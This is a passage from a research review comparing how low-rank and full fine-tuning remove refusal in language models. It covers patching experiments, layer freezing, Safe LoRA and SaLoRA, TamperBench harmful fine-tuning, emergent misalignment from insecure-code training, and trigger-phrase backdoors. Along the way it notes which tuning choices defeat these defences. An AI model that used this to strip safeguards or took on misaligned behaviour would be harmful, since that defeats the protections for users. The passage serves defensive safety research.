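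The distinction therefore survived harmful training, but safety training hadn't created it. Probes on three base models scored 0.91 to 0.94, nearly as high as the 0.95 to 0.98 for the corresponding chat models. Harmful training did move the probe's scores for many prompts past the cut-off from the original model. With that cut-off, the probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 tests. This fits the learning view well, since the models still represented the difference but had stopped acting on it.

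Next, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's whole activation with the original's at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this restored the refusal rate to at most 5% at layer 12 and to between 77% and 91% at layer 15. The layers above could still produce refusals when given undamaged input, even though they carried the harmful update. In each of the other models, refusal also returned fairly abruptly at some depth.

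Restoring a single direction rarely had the same effect. When the researchers restored only the strongest direction of the difference between the two models' activations, they recovered 0% to about 40% of the effect in Llama and Yi, but 89% to 100% in the larger OLMo 2. They also restored the original refusal direction in the damaged models. In Llama, this brought refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% originally. In Qwen, refusal reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless prompts, having refused none before. Removing one direction may be enough to stop a model refusing, but fine-tuning evidently does something that restoring that direction doesn't undo.

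### Freezing the site

If fine-tuning breaks refusal by changing a particular part of the model, freezing that part should preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tried this with individual weights. They ranked the weights of a Llama 2 chat model by importance for refusals, froze the most important ones and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples.

Freezing weights noticeably lowered the attack success rate only with ten examples, where freezing 48% of the weights cut the rate from 53% to 34% and freezing 67% cut it to 23%. With 50 examples, the rate was 91% whether nothing or 48% was frozen, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 85%. With 100 examples, it was 94% in the first two cases and 89% with 67% frozen.

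Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses when w₁ + w₂ is above zero, and that w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0. All of the refusal comes from w₁, so they would freeze w₁. But training can still move w₂ to −6, and the model then complies. Their importance score multiplies each weight by its gradient, so w₂ would have scored zero however much changing it could affect refusal. The score identifies weights that produce refusal now, but it can miss weights that could override it.

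Lee and colleagues instead froze whole layers, from the bottom of the network up to about the depth at which clean activations restored refusal (the first 18 of 32 layers in Llama). After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to 3% or less in all six models. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result, so the failure wasn't specific to adapters. They also tested SPPFT, an earlier defence that freezes a band of middle layers, on four models, and refusal was 19% or less in each.

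Freezing Llama's first 18 layers also moved the damage deeper. To bring refusal back, the researchers had to restore clean activations at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. When they froze only the first six layers, the depth stayed at layer 15. Training seems to cause the damage in one place by default but can cause it elsewhere when that place is frozen.

Which layers were frozen still mattered when there were few harmful examples. After fine-tuning on five, Llama had a refusal rate of 91% to 96% with its lower layers frozen, compared with 16% to 24% with the same number of upper layers frozen and at most 5% with none frozen. By 25 examples, the protection from freezing the lower layers had collapsed. Freezing them could help a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but anyone who can choose the number of harmful examples could easily get around it.

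Refusal rates slightly understate the effect of freezing the lower layers. At 100 examples, Llama Guard classified fewer answers as unsafe in every model with frozen lower layers. For the larger OLMo 2, the unsafe share was 23% to 63%, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Many of these answers restated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical, but contained no phrase that the scorer counted as a refusal. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had almost no such effect.

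Springer and colleagues would expect any fixed barrier to fail eventually, because the directions that refusal is sensitive to can move as the weights change.

### Removing the strongest part of the update

Someone who has both the original and the damaged model can instead try to repair the update. Lee and colleagues split each matrix's harmful update into singular directions and removed the strongest two. In four models, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. However, the random pairs also made up less of the update, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The repaired models refused fewer than 1% of harmless prompts on average, so the repair didn't simply make them refuse prompts of every kind.

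Two of the sixteen directions accounted for most of the damage, which shows that the damage was concentrated. It doesn't show that the damage was in the place where safety training had made its changes, because those directions come from the harmful update. The result therefore supports the low-rank view less strongly than it seems to. Palit and colleagues got a very similar result for facts about invented people, where refusal played no part.

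The repair was also fragile. For Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate when the adapter covered only the attention matrices and training was short. Extending the adapter to the feed-forward matrices cut this to 74%, and training for eight passes through the data instead of three cut it to 35%. Both are ordinary choices a user might make for unrelated reasons. When Lee and colleagues tested a fine-tune designed to defeat the repair, removing the top two directions restored no refusal.

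Longer training made the update both larger and more concentrated. Its strongest two directions held about 50% of the squared norm after one pass and 61% after eight, while the norm of the whole update grew from 0.20 to 0.70. The part left after the repair still roughly tripled, from about 0.14 to 0.44, and refusal after the repair fell from 85% to 34%. The leftover directions apparently suppressed refusal once they were large enough, as one would expect if size matters as well as direction.

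### Two fences on opposite sides

Some versions of LoRA try to protect safety by restricting where the adapter can act. The two most relevant here restrict it in nearly opposite ways, so their success may not show that safety has its own place in the weights.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, push an adapter towards the alignment directions. They take the difference V between a chat model's matrix and its base version, and replace the adapter's update ΔW with

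(VVᵀ/‖V‖) · ΔW

where ‖V‖ is the norm of V. They do this only in layers where the result would point in a sufficiently different direction from the original update, on the theory that those layers have strayed furthest from alignment.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, instead keep the adapter out of directions associated with refusal. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model, find the 32 strongest output directions in each matrix, and prevent the adapter from adding anything along them. Safe LoRA confines the update mostly to one set of safety directions, derived from weights, whereas SaLoRA excludes it from a different set, derived from outputs. It would be odd if both methods worked by protecting the same place. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) compares such defences and points out that using a low-rank adapter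 doesn't by itself determine what they protect.

Safe LoRA is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of cancellation. If harmful training worked by reversing the strongest alignment directions, the dangerous part of the update would lie in those directions. Safe LoRA would keep that part, because a projection preserves movement along a direction whether it goes forwards or backwards.

### Protection or shrinkage

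After rank-8 training on 100 harmful examples, a Llama 2 chat model had an attack success rate of 96%. Safe LoRA reduced this to 3%, the same as the original model, and raised the conversation score from 4.54 to 6.34, close to the original 6.31. However, discarding the adapter would have worked just as well, because the model learned nothing worth keeping from these examples.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 51% and the attack success rate to 45%. With Safe LoRA applied to 7 layers, the summary score was 50% and the attack success rate fell to 9%. On Llama 3 8B, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 21% to 10% with almost no loss in the summary score. So Safe LoRA can reduce harm without removing everything the model learned from fine-tuning.

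The projection may restore safety largely by making the update smaller. V is the difference between two fully trained matrices, so when it is square, it normally has full rank. Its directions then span the whole space, and an exact projection onto all of them would leave the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues report that an exact version also restored safety, which is hard to explain unless numerical errors altered the update. The formula they mainly use scales the update along each direction by the square of that direction's strength in V. A direction a third as strong as the strongest keeps only a ninth as much of the update, so most of the update can disappear.

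Lee and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from this. They applied a similar projection to harmful adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, which left 8–17% of each update's norm. As a control, they shrank the original updates to the same size without changing their direction. For adapters on all the main matrices, refusal returned to 88–96% with projection and 48–78% with shrinking. For attention-only adapters, the ranges were 80–94% and 28–70%. Shrinking alone therefore accounted for much of the benefit, but the choice of directions also helped. For fine-tunes designed to defeat the top-two repair, shrinking worked as well as projection.

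The choice of reference model also seems to matter little. Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results whether they subtracted the base model or a chat model that had lost its refusals through harmful training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to Qwen 2 and found that most projections were identical whether a base model or a model tuned on 500 safety examples helped define the subspace. These weight differences may all contain the same safety directions, but a method that mainly shrinks the update would be just as insensitive to the reference.

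### What SaLoRA protects

In tests by SaLoRA's developers, models trained on harmless Alpaca data gave fewer unsafe answers with SaLoRA than with Safe LoRA. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer after training at rank 16.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
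| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

After training on common-sense questions at rank 16, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA's higher score depended on starting the adapter from values chosen to suit the new task. Without them, it learned less well than ordinary LoRA. The safety constraint alone therefore seems to hinder learning, which could explain some of the safety it preserves.

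Mistral ended up safer than it started. Protecting the refusal mechanism from change can't explain this, because that would at best have kept the unsafe share at 47.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety features grew relatively stronger as others weakened. They didn't test whether blocking 32 random directions, or 32 directions important for some other topic, would have protected refusal as well.

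According to the SaLoRA paper, SaLoRA works because it preserves the features the model uses to recognise harmful prompts, which ordinary LoRA disturbs. As evidence, the paper reports that a probe's accuracy dropped by more than ten points in every layer after LoRA training but hardly changed after SaLoRA. Later probes by Lee and colleagues suggest that LoRA may disturb these features less than this drop implies, because a probe with a fixed cut-off can lose accuracy even when the model still separates the prompts well.

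The main tests of SaLoRA used harmless data, so the loss of refusal it prevented was a side effect of fine-tuning. Training on harmful examples is a harder test, because an adapter that can't change a layer's output along 32 directions can still change it along thousands of others, which later layers also use.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports good results on harmful data with GuardSpace, which kept harmfulness low even when up to 20% of the data was unsafe. Most of the protection came from a constraint that the adapter must leave the model's activations on a set of harmful prompts unchanged. If the columns of Xₕ are the inputs that those prompts produce at some layer, the constraint is roughly

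ΔW · Xₕ = 0

An adapter that satisfies this constraint can't teach the model a new response to those prompts, or to others with similar inputs. That makes it a promising defence, and it weakens the argument by Ponkshe and colleagues that projections can't reduce harm without a comparable loss of useful learning. But it provides little evidence about where safety is. Applying the same constraint to cooking questions instead of harmful prompts would presumably preserve a model's answers about cooking, but that wouldn't show that cooking has its own place in the weights.

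*CSULoRA* (2026), which also uses the difference between a chat model and its base, acknowledges that the resulting subspace is only a proxy for safety and may be entangled with other learning. To show that such a subspace is specific to safety, a defence that uses it would have to outperform an equally large restriction built from another topic, with the size of the updates and the amount learned held equal.

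## Does low rank protect safety better than full fine-tuning?

The three explanations also imply different results for a simpler test, which compares two training runs that use the same data and differ only in method or rank. On the low-rank view, a low rank should protect refusal much less than it protects general knowledge. On the learning view, it should protect refusal only when the data don't teach compliance. If direction, size and curvature matter most, rank should have no consistent effect of its own.

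The answer depends heavily on the training data. Low-rank fine-tuning gives no visible protection when all the data is harmful. In some experiments where the harmful content was sparse or hidden, it damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. With harmless data, it sometimes did less damage.

### Wholly harmful data

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a standardized test of how easily someone can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights on harmful data, using both methods. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. The average score was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA.

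For each model and method, Hossain and colleagues searched over training configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The search keeps a badly chosen learning rate from skewing the comparison. Without the limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that impaired may comply with harmful requests without being much help to the people making them.

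This is good evidence that a low rank doesn't stop a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone trains once with ordinary settings, because picking the worst result can hide a difference between the methods. If one method removed refusal in almost every configuration and the other in only a few, both would still get a high score. The average also includes models that refused little before tampering, such as a Mistral chat model that already scored 0.64.

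Larger models were no harder to change with LoRA. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

### A few harmful examples in a large dataset

An earlier paper, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), found LoRA less safe than full fine-tuning when harmful examples made up a small part of the data. The paper studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's developers built it by training Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on conversations about images and ordinary text conversations. Each size of LLaVA has a fully fine-tuned version and a LoRA version trained on the same data.

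Zong and colleagues gave these models text-only harmful requests. They also retrained the models after removing 247 training examples that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The table gives the share of requests that the models answered without a standard refusal phrase. "Attack text" means the requests included an added instruction designed to defeat refusal, and XSTest is a separate set of 200 unsafe questions.

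| Model and test | Vicuna | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain requests | 3.28% | 6.45% | 10.62% | 5.77% | 5.96% |
| 7B, attack text | 69.42% | 78.27% | 82.31% | 73.27% | 75.96% |
| 7B, XSTest | 9.50% | 26.50% | 31.00% | 22.50% | 21.50% |
| 13B, plain requests | 0.38% | 2.12% | 4.42% | 1.73% | 0.96% |
| 13B, attack text | 49.81% | 74.23% | 82.69% | 63.46% | 63.27% |
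| 13B, XSTest | 5.50% | 10.00% | 14.50% | 6.50% | 10.50% |

With the flagged examples included, LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning in every row, though the differences on plain requests were small, about 21 requests out of 500 for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. With the flagged examples removed, the difference on plain requests nearly disappeared for the smaller model and slightly reversed for the larger one. On XSTest, the larger model still failed to refuse eight more questions with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

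Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small datasets and so absorbs a small amount of harmful material more easily. The results with cleaned data support part of this. Removing the flagged examples helped LoRA more than full fine-tuning in all six rows, although the difference in the last row was one question.

The stated reason is more doubtful, because neither method used a small dataset. The flagged examples were mixed into the same large dataset for both, and LoRA usually learns less than full fine-tuning from large datasets. Learning rate could explain the result just as well, since people often train LoRA at a much higher rate. One could test the explanation by comparing the probability each model gives the flagged answers, which should be higher for LoRA if it learned them more easily.

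LoRA also didn't forget less than full fine-tuning in this experiment. For the smaller Vicuna model, the average score on two language tests fell by 8.8 points with LoRA and 6.5 with full fine-tuning. For the larger model, it fell by 5.2 points with LoRA and 4.8 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs seem to have disturbed the original model somewhat more in general, and the damage wasn't limited to refusal.

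LoRA may instead have learned the flagged examples no better than full fine-tuning did, but generalised more from them. Full fine-tuning might be able to fit a few odd examples as exceptions, while a low-rank adapter would have to make a broader change.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best evidence for that idea comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful data. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code and had another model judge whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

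After rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code, 3.4% of the chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four random seeds and also appeared in the base model (1.8% after LoRA, 0.1% after full fine-tuning). LoRA training on secure code for the same requests produced almost no misaligned answers, so the misalignment depended on the flaws in the code.

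Misalignment also fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Models with higher ranks more often answered ordinary questions with code, which left fewer prose answers that could be misaligned. But the rate among coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one model at each rank, and rank 32 gave 5.1% here but 3.4% in the main comparison, so the smaller differences between ranks could be noise. The drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is probably too large to be noise.

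This is the reverse of the usual pattern for forgetting, in which lower ranks do less damage.

### Reusing a trait the model already has

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the result to the adapter's limited capacity. Learning to write subtly insecure code without changing other behavior takes a fairly specific change to the model. The model already has a "persona" direction in its activations that is associated with misaligned answers, and shifting activations along it makes insecure code slightly more likely. A low-rank adapter can't easily make the specific change, so training uses the existing direction, which affects answers on every subject. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to make the specific change, so it doesn't have to use the persona direction.

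They found the direction by subtracting the model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, then compared it with the shift in activations that each training run caused. The cosine similarity was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. So LoRA moved the model slightly towards the persona, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

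The direction also affects behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to the activations of another with the same pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction.

They also measured how the training loss changed as they pushed the original model towards the persona. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and close to zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona does reduce the loss. But the slope was also negative for secure code, at −0.37, and LoRA training on secure code didn't move the model towards the persona. Evidently, the fact that moving towards the persona reduces the loss isn't enough by itself to make training move the model that way.

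LoRA may also have learned less. Drake and Eberstadt trained it at half the learning rate of full fine-tuning, although the usual advice is a rate about ten times higher. The rank-1 model wrote insecure code in only 1.4% of cases, compared with about 11% for the fully fine-tuned model. Perhaps any model goes through a misaligned stage before it learns the narrow skill.

Their checkpoints are evidence against this. After 11 steps, the fully fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 3.1% of the time, already more often than the rank-1 model did at the end of its training. At that point, most of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were still prose, and only 6 of 800 were misaligned. The misalignment rate was no higher at any later checkpoint.

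The size of the update doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised large weight changes during full fine-tuning, misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code. They ran each penalty strength only once. These runs show that shrinking a full update doesn't produce the misalignment seen with LoRA, but they don't show whether a smaller LoRA update would still produce it.

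"Capacity" also can't just mean the number of trainable weights, because even rank-one adapters on every matrix of a model this size have millions of them. If low rank is responsible, the restriction on the form of the update probably matters more than how much information the update can hold.

### When the harm is obvious

Full fine-tuning offered no such protection when the training answers were openly harmful. After training on bad medical advice, about 22% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. The rate was 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after advice on extreme sports, although the sports advice was independently rated the most explicitly harmful of the three.

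Drake and Eberstadt propose that whether fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned depends on the method's capacity and the "distance" between the training task and broad misalignment. Bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, so a model that learns it becomes broadly misaligned whatever the method. Insecure code is further away, so a model trained on it becomes broadly misaligned only if it takes the shortcut.

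This account is plausible but hard to test at present. Their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code. They predict that a LoRA adapter trained on medical advice at this size would also spread misalignment, but they didn't train one.

The advantage of full fine-tuning on insecure code may also be specific to this model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Drake and Eberstadt also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. They suggest that code may be closer to misalignment in GPT-4o, but nobody can check that without access to its weights.

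### Doubts about rank-one results

Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) questioned how robust emergent misalignment is in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment appeared in the first stage at both ranks. In the second stage, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and the third stage hardly brought it back.

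The model's apparent resistance to misalignment came mostly from the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, they could misalign the model again.

They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a rank-one adapter suddenly changes direction when misalignment begins. Their adapter's direction changed sharply at around step 200, but misalignment didn't start then. In later stages the direction changed repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

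These doubts apply most directly to claims about how misalignment starts and how easily it goes away. They weaken the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning less, because Drake and Eberstadt used the same training answers for both methods, so the length of those answers can't explain the difference. But they are a good reason to repeat the comparison across ranks with several seeds and other datasets.

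Emergent misalignment is also a poor proxy for loss of refusal, because it concerns harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas refusal tests use harmful requests. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT and found no strong effect, so a model can apparently be misaligned in this way and still refuse harmful requests.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that fine-tuning may also weaken refusal without causing noticeable misalignment. They compared the change from each training run with the difference in activations between the chat model and its base version. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the chat model strongly back towards the base model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether the code was secure or insecure. Only LoRA on insecure code produced noticeable misalignment. If refusal depends on what chat training added, all four runs might have weakened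 it to some extent, but Drake and Eberstadt didn't test refusal.

### Hidden triggers and wrong labels

If low-rank adapters are worse at learning exceptions, they should also be worse at learning backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Liang, Hu and colleagues found that they are, both in theory and in experiments, in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025).

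Their theory concerns how a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. Consider a single layer with inputs x and x′. In full fine-tuning, a step on x changes the output for x′ in proportion to xᵀx′. In the first step of LoRA training, when B is still zero, the change is in proportion to

xᵀAᵀAx′

The matrix AᵀA has rank r at most, so any difference between two inputs that lies outside those r directions has no effect. Suppose the clean input is (1, 0), the trigger changes it to (1, 1), and A is the single row (1, 0). Then A turns both inputs into 1, and the adapter can't give them different outputs. A higher rank leaves fewer places where a trigger can go unnoticed. (The theory assumes that this relation stays fixed throughout training, which isn't strictly true, because A changes too.)

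Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with BERT-large, an older language model, on tasks with two possible labels. When a small share of the training examples contained a trigger, LoRA resisted the backdoor up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks. Raising the rank weakened this resistance.

When they instead flipped the labels of randomly chosen examples, with no trigger, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and low ranks did worse than high ones. The theorem doesn't really predict this, since it implies that LoRA should respond less to bad data in general. Liang and colleagues add a looser argument that noise more easily disrupts an overly simple model. The result still fits the idea about exceptions, because a restricted model may have to change its general rule to fit a wrong label that a flexible model can learn as a special case.

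However, their rank comparison is flawed because they trained the low-rank adapters at ten times the learning rate of the high-rank ones. The lower learning rate could explain why the high-rank adapters coped better with wrong labels. It is less likely to explain the backdoor result, because it should have made the backdoor harder to learn at high rank, not easier.

The effect was much smaller in a language model that generates text. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on instruction data, 2% of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Attacks using three kinds of trigger succeeded 91%, 93% and 87% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 85%, 89% and 85% after LoRA. The success rate was lower after LoRA for every trigger, but it was still at least 85%.

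Harmful fine-tuning is also quite different from training on random wrong labels, because every bad example trains the model toward the same behavior. The closest parallel is probably LLaVA's training data, where a few harmful conversations were scattered among many ordinary ones. LoRA did worse there too, which may not be a coincidence.

### Harmless data and image models

Low-rank fine-tuning is most likely to protect safety when the new data contain nothing harmful. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that training on general instructions reduced refusal much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data with either method could make models more harmful, so any protection is incomplete.

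In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning at several ranks on image generators. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion, each modified with one of 11 methods to stop it producing violent or sexual images. They fine-tuned these models on ordinary captioned photographs and checked whether unsafe images came back. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that more of the safety survived.

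LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning for six of the 11 safety methods, sometimes by a lot. For the method STEREO, LoRA scored 0.92 and full fine-tuning scored 0.38. The two were equal for one method, and LoRA scored lower for the other four. One of those four differences was negligible, but for SPM the scores were 0.57 with LoRA and 0.68 with full fine-tuning, and for UCE they were 0.82 and 0.94.

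Rank had a more consistent effect. Alam and colleagues tried ranks 4, 8 and 16 with four safety methods on three versions of Stable Diffusion. In all 12 combinations of method and version, robustness fell each time the rank rose. For SPM on the oldest version, robustness was 0.74 at rank 4, 0.57 at rank 8 and 0.40 at rank 16. Alam and colleagues suggest that a small adapter stays within a small part of the weight space and is unlikely to disturb safety features elsewhere.

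The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is much less fair than the comparison between ranks. LoRA was trained for 1 to 3 passes through the data and full fine-tuning for 10 to 20, at the same learning rate. LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate, so it probably learned far less. The adapters also covered only attention layers, while full fine-tuning changed the whole image-generating network. LoRA's advantage might disappear if both methods learned equally well.

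The scores themselves are hard to interpret. The published formula is

robustness = 1/(1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. With no change, this gives 0.5. One of the safety methods, SalUn, left a harmfulness of about 0.2 on a scale of 100, so there was almost no room for it to fall, and by this formula its robustness could not exceed 0.55. Alam and colleagues report 1.00 for it after LoRA. They must have scaled the numbers in some other way, so the ordering of the scores is more informative than their size.

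Image safety methods also differ from refusal training in that they try to remove the model's ability to draw something, whereas a chat model trained to refuse usually still has the relevant knowledge. Low-rank fine-tuning might be better at leaving an ability suppressed than at preserving refusals.

### What each comparison controls

The table shows which comparisons control for the main alternative explanations. "Yes" means the researchers kept the factor equal or tuned it separately for each method, and "partly" means they tested it in only one direction or have indirect evidence that it was similar. "No" covers everything else.

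| Comparison | Learning rate | Update norm | Fit to new task | Adapted layers | Starting safety | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, methods | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zong and colleagues, methods | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drake and Eberstadt, methods | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Drake and Eberstadt, ranks | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
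| Liang and colleagues, methods | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, ranks | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alam and colleagues, methods | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alam and colleagues, ranks | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Learning rate may be the most important of these, because it can reverse a result. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a related task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 training runs for each method. At the initial learning rates, LoRA was about two percentage points less accurate. After the researchers chose a better rate for each method, LoRA was 0.4 points more accurate, and the two were statistically equivalent. In their safety training, Mou and colleagues also used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They found that too high a rate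 caused catastrophic forgetting in full fine-tuning, while too low a rate made LoRA learn slowly.

Using the same learning rate for both methods therefore probably makes LoRA look gentler than it would be in normal use. Drake and Eberstadt's result is unusual because they gave LoRA the lower rate and it still caused more misalignment. They also tried full fine-tuning at three rates and for one to three passes through the data, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned in any of these runs.

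No one matched the size of the low-rank and full fine-tuning updates. Researchers could shrink the larger update until both had the same norm, then test refusal again. If the difference in refusal vanished, size would explain it better than rank.

Each study started low-rank and full fine-tuning from the same models and scored the results in the same way, so neither the models' initial safety nor the scoring method biases these comparisons. Both matter when generalising from one study to another. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, for example, LoRA training on the same tasks made the smallest model more harmful on average but made an initially unsafe model safer, so a comparison on either model alone could have suggested a different rule. The studies also scored different things, from refusal phrases in LLaVA's answers to the content of generated images.

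How well each model fits the new task is the hardest factor to judge from the published results. In some of Biderman and colleagues' experiments, comparing models that had learned the task equally well considerably reduced LoRA's advantage in general forgetting. Researchers could study refusal the same way by saving checkpoints throughout LoRA and full fine-tuning on maths problems, pairing those with equal maths accuracy, and comparing how many harmful requests each one refuses.
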